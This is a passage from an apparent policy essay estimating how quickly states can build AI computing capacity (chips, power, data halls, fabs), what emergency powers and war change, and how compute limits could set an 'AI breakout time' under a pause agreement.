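| 1 year | Up to 100,000 | Chips, or power if no old industrial site is available | Could begin | Up to 115 million chat users |
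| 3 years | 0.1–2 million | Halls and power | Yes, at least on the scale of 2025 | Everyone in a country of 60 million, and 250,000 to 5 million agents if chat use is low |
| 5 years | 0.6–6 million | Place in the chip queue | Yes, but some way behind the leaders | As above, with 1.5 to 15 million agents |

The upper figure for one year assumes that the state fits out an old industrial building and either buys out another customer's delivery or orders chips immediately. After that, the upper figures follow the projected pace of the UAE campus. The lower figure for five years assumes that the state waits as long for its first hall as it would in Germany, then expands at half the pace of Abilene.

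If the sellers refuse, the state can add almost nothing to the chips it has for at least five years, however much it spends, because even TSMC needs five to seven years to bring a new process to full output.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) concludes that mid-sized economies "likely face insurmountable barriers to independent frontier AI development." This seems right if "frontier" means the best model in the world at the time. It is too pessimistic about reaching a fixed level of capability, since 100,000 H100e can reproduce the largest known run of 2025 and will need less time to do so each year. Independence is harder to achieve than capability because the state would still rely on foreign chips, spare parts and updates.

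The UAE also shows why peacetime lead times may mislead. An Iranian drone hit a data center of Amazon's cloud division in the Middle East during the war of 2026, and Iran has threatened the Stargate campus. The war disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, through which building materials arrive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues model a short war as a six-month delay and a long one as a year, which would raise the Emirati figure from 22 months to 28 or 34. They had little data on the war's effects and present these as illustrations. An attack can also destroy capacity that already exists, so for a state within range of an enemy the formula needs another term:

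F(t) = R(t) + min[H(t), P(t), C(t)] − L(t)

L is the capacity lost to attack, sabotage or a supplier's refusal to maintain the machines. One very large training cluster is more exposed than a service spread over dozens of buildings, because a successful strike on the cluster's substation could stop the whole training run. A similar strike on the dispersed service would cut off only the users served by one building, until engineers moved them to another.

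### What emergency powers can shorten

Companies already pay a lot for speed, which limits how much time extra public money alone could save. In the financial model of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, delaying a 100-megawatt data center in the United States by a year costs its owner $543 million, about 5% of the project's value, while a doubling of electricity prices costs $441 million. A builder with that much at stake will already pay for overtime and expensive generators. Unlike a company, a government can use legal power to waive a permit, take over a building or change the order in which a supplier serves its customers.

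| Link | What emergency powers can shorten | What they can't shorten much |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Permits, land purchase, construction (with more shifts or a requisitioned building) | Delivery of cooling equipment, testing under load |
| Power | Wait for a grid connection or turbine, by taking someone else's | Manufacture of turbines and transformers, construction of long lines |
| Installed chips | Other users' contracts and notice periods | Upgrades to a slow network |
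| New chips | Wait in the queues of Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers | About 6 to 10 months of wafer processing, packaging and installation |
| Fab | Permits, construction, hesitation about demand | Delivery of tools, three to five months per round of test wafers, yield learning |
| Lithography | Wait for a place in ASML's queue | Production of optics, training of specialists |
| Training | Some testing before release | Experiments, the computation itself |

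A government can save the most time on data halls and power. By requisitioning a suitable factory, it can skip most of the 18 to 24 months that a new shell usually takes. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that on-site generation can let a US data center start operating a year or more earlier, although buying the equipment typically takes one to two years. A government that took generators from other users could avoid most of that wait. In the UAE, officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first.

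More shifts help less with fabs. TSMC's first fab in Kumamoto took 32 months even with round-the-clock crews. Engineers then have to run a series of experiments before the machines can make working wafers. If a new process needs six successive rounds of test wafers, those rounds take 18 to 30 months, however many people are on site.

AI might reduce the number of rounds by choosing better experiments. Needing three rounds instead of six would save 9 to 15 months, which in some countries is more than a government could save by waiving permits. AI could also draw up building plans and do the grid studies that hold up many data centers. It can't move a wafer through its hundreds of steps much faster, because physical processes limit the speed of each step. Robots could relieve the shortage of electricians and pipefitters, but they would have to be built first, so they could help very little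 within one year even if they matter a great deal over five.

Most emergency measures only move a state forward in a queue. If the US government claimed a million H100e ahead of American cloud companies, the order would use up about half a month of Nvidia's output at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026, and those companies would get their chips about two weeks late. The country's total computing power would stay the same. If the chips came from foreign customers' orders, the United States would gain computing power and other countries would lose the same amount. Two governments with equal claims on the same supplier could also outbid each other for months without increasing the supply of chips.

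Raising the world's total supply takes much longer. Suppliers can get more wafers from existing machines within months, as TSMC has done by converting older tools. But a purchase guarantee for lithography machines would probably have little effect before 2028, and a fab begun today would take three to five years to reach full output. In a crisis lasting less than two years, states would therefore rely mostly on chips that already exist or are on order.

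War would speed up some parts of construction and slow others. Governments accept costs and risks in wartime that no company would, and they can end disputes over land or permits in a day. But they also draft workers, ration fuel and lose access to foreign parts. A data center depends on more imported components than most wartime factories did, so whether a state built faster or slower than in peacetime would probably depend on whether it had a secure supply of chips and transformers.

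### Breakout time for AI

Some writing on pausing AI development treats conversion time as something an agreement could control. *AI Breakout Time* starts from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was meant to keep the country at least a year from a bomb. The paper proposes limits that would keep any skilled and well-funded group two to three years from dangerous AI, which it defines as AI that improves itself without human help or that enables attacks with biological weapons. With a target of two to three years, the real time would be at least one year even if the estimate was badly wrong.

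Under this proposal, the limit on chips depends on which models remain available, since a better model helps researchers develop the next one. In the proposal's illustration, the limit might need to be half as high if a pause allows OpenAI's GPT-6 as it would be if the pause allowed only Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.0. Developers would also destroy the parameters of some existing models, but this would set everyone back only as far as the best open-weight models, which have already spread too widely to recall.

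The post describes where the comparison with uranium fails. Enriched uranium doesn't help a state enrich more uranium, but AI chips and models speed up AI research. The Iran deal also applied to a country without a bomb, whereas large stocks of AI chips already exist and nobody monitors most of them.

A breakout time of two years requires control over chips already in use. To keep a state two years away from completing a training run of the size extrapolated for summer 2026, an agreement would have to limit the state to about 100,000 H100s. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, the state would do best to wait 13 months and then train for 11, so the limit would have to drop to about 66,000. China already has around 18 times the first limit domestically, and the United States has about 250 times. An agreement that restricted only new chips would therefore leave both countries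 months away from such a run.

The calculation assumes that danger depends on the size of a training run, which may be wrong. A developer might reach a dangerous capability with much less computing power by improving an existing model, and the breakout time would then be shorter than any estimate based on chip counts.

### What to count in a balance of power

In a crisis that lasts weeks, fielded capacity is nearly all that matters. By the estimates above, the United States has roughly 8 to 25 times as many H100e on its soil as China, and no building program would change that ratio within three months. The few latent assets that matter are nearly complete, such as racks waiting for installation, which crews could have running in four to six weeks. An analyst would also want to know who holds the passwords and model parameters, which chips share a fast network, and whether the government could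 legally take them.

Outsiders know of only part of the world's AI computing capacity. In September 2026, Epoch AI said its database covered an estimated 44% of it. Most of the rest is presumably in smaller data centers, which would matter little for a large training run but a lot for a service with many users.

A state can also have influence over chips it can't use. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare the hosts of AI data centers to oil exporters and argue that even a single-digit share of world capacity would give a country leverage if it could credibly threaten to take that capacity offline. Epoch AI projected 490,000 H100e for October 2026 at one site in Johor, Malaysia. That is only a little more than 1% of the world's running capacity, but losing it could interrupt a training run or a service for a foreign company that rents it. The Malaysian government could cut the power within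 hours, long before it could run its own model there, which would depend on engineers, software and foreign support.

In a rivalry that lasts years, today's installed chips matter less because newer chips soon provide most of the capacity. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold in 2027 will have about 1.6 times the capacity of all chips sold before then. The balance between rivals then depends on how fast memory, packaging and wafer production grow, and on who can buy from whom. China's large power supply helps it little until it has more chips, but could become an important advantage in the 2030s if its memory and chip makers catch up.

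Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe computing power as the fastest to amass of the three main inputs to AI, ahead of talent and data. For a rich buyer, this is true only while sellers cooperate. It could buy 2 million H100e in three years if they do and almost none if they don't, so an estimate of its latent capacity should include both figures and the likelihood of a cutoff. Long-term contracts help in ordinary times, but chips already in the country are safer in a crisis. A government that expects to need computing power at short notice therefore has a reason to buy more than it currently uses, even though the chips lose value quickly.
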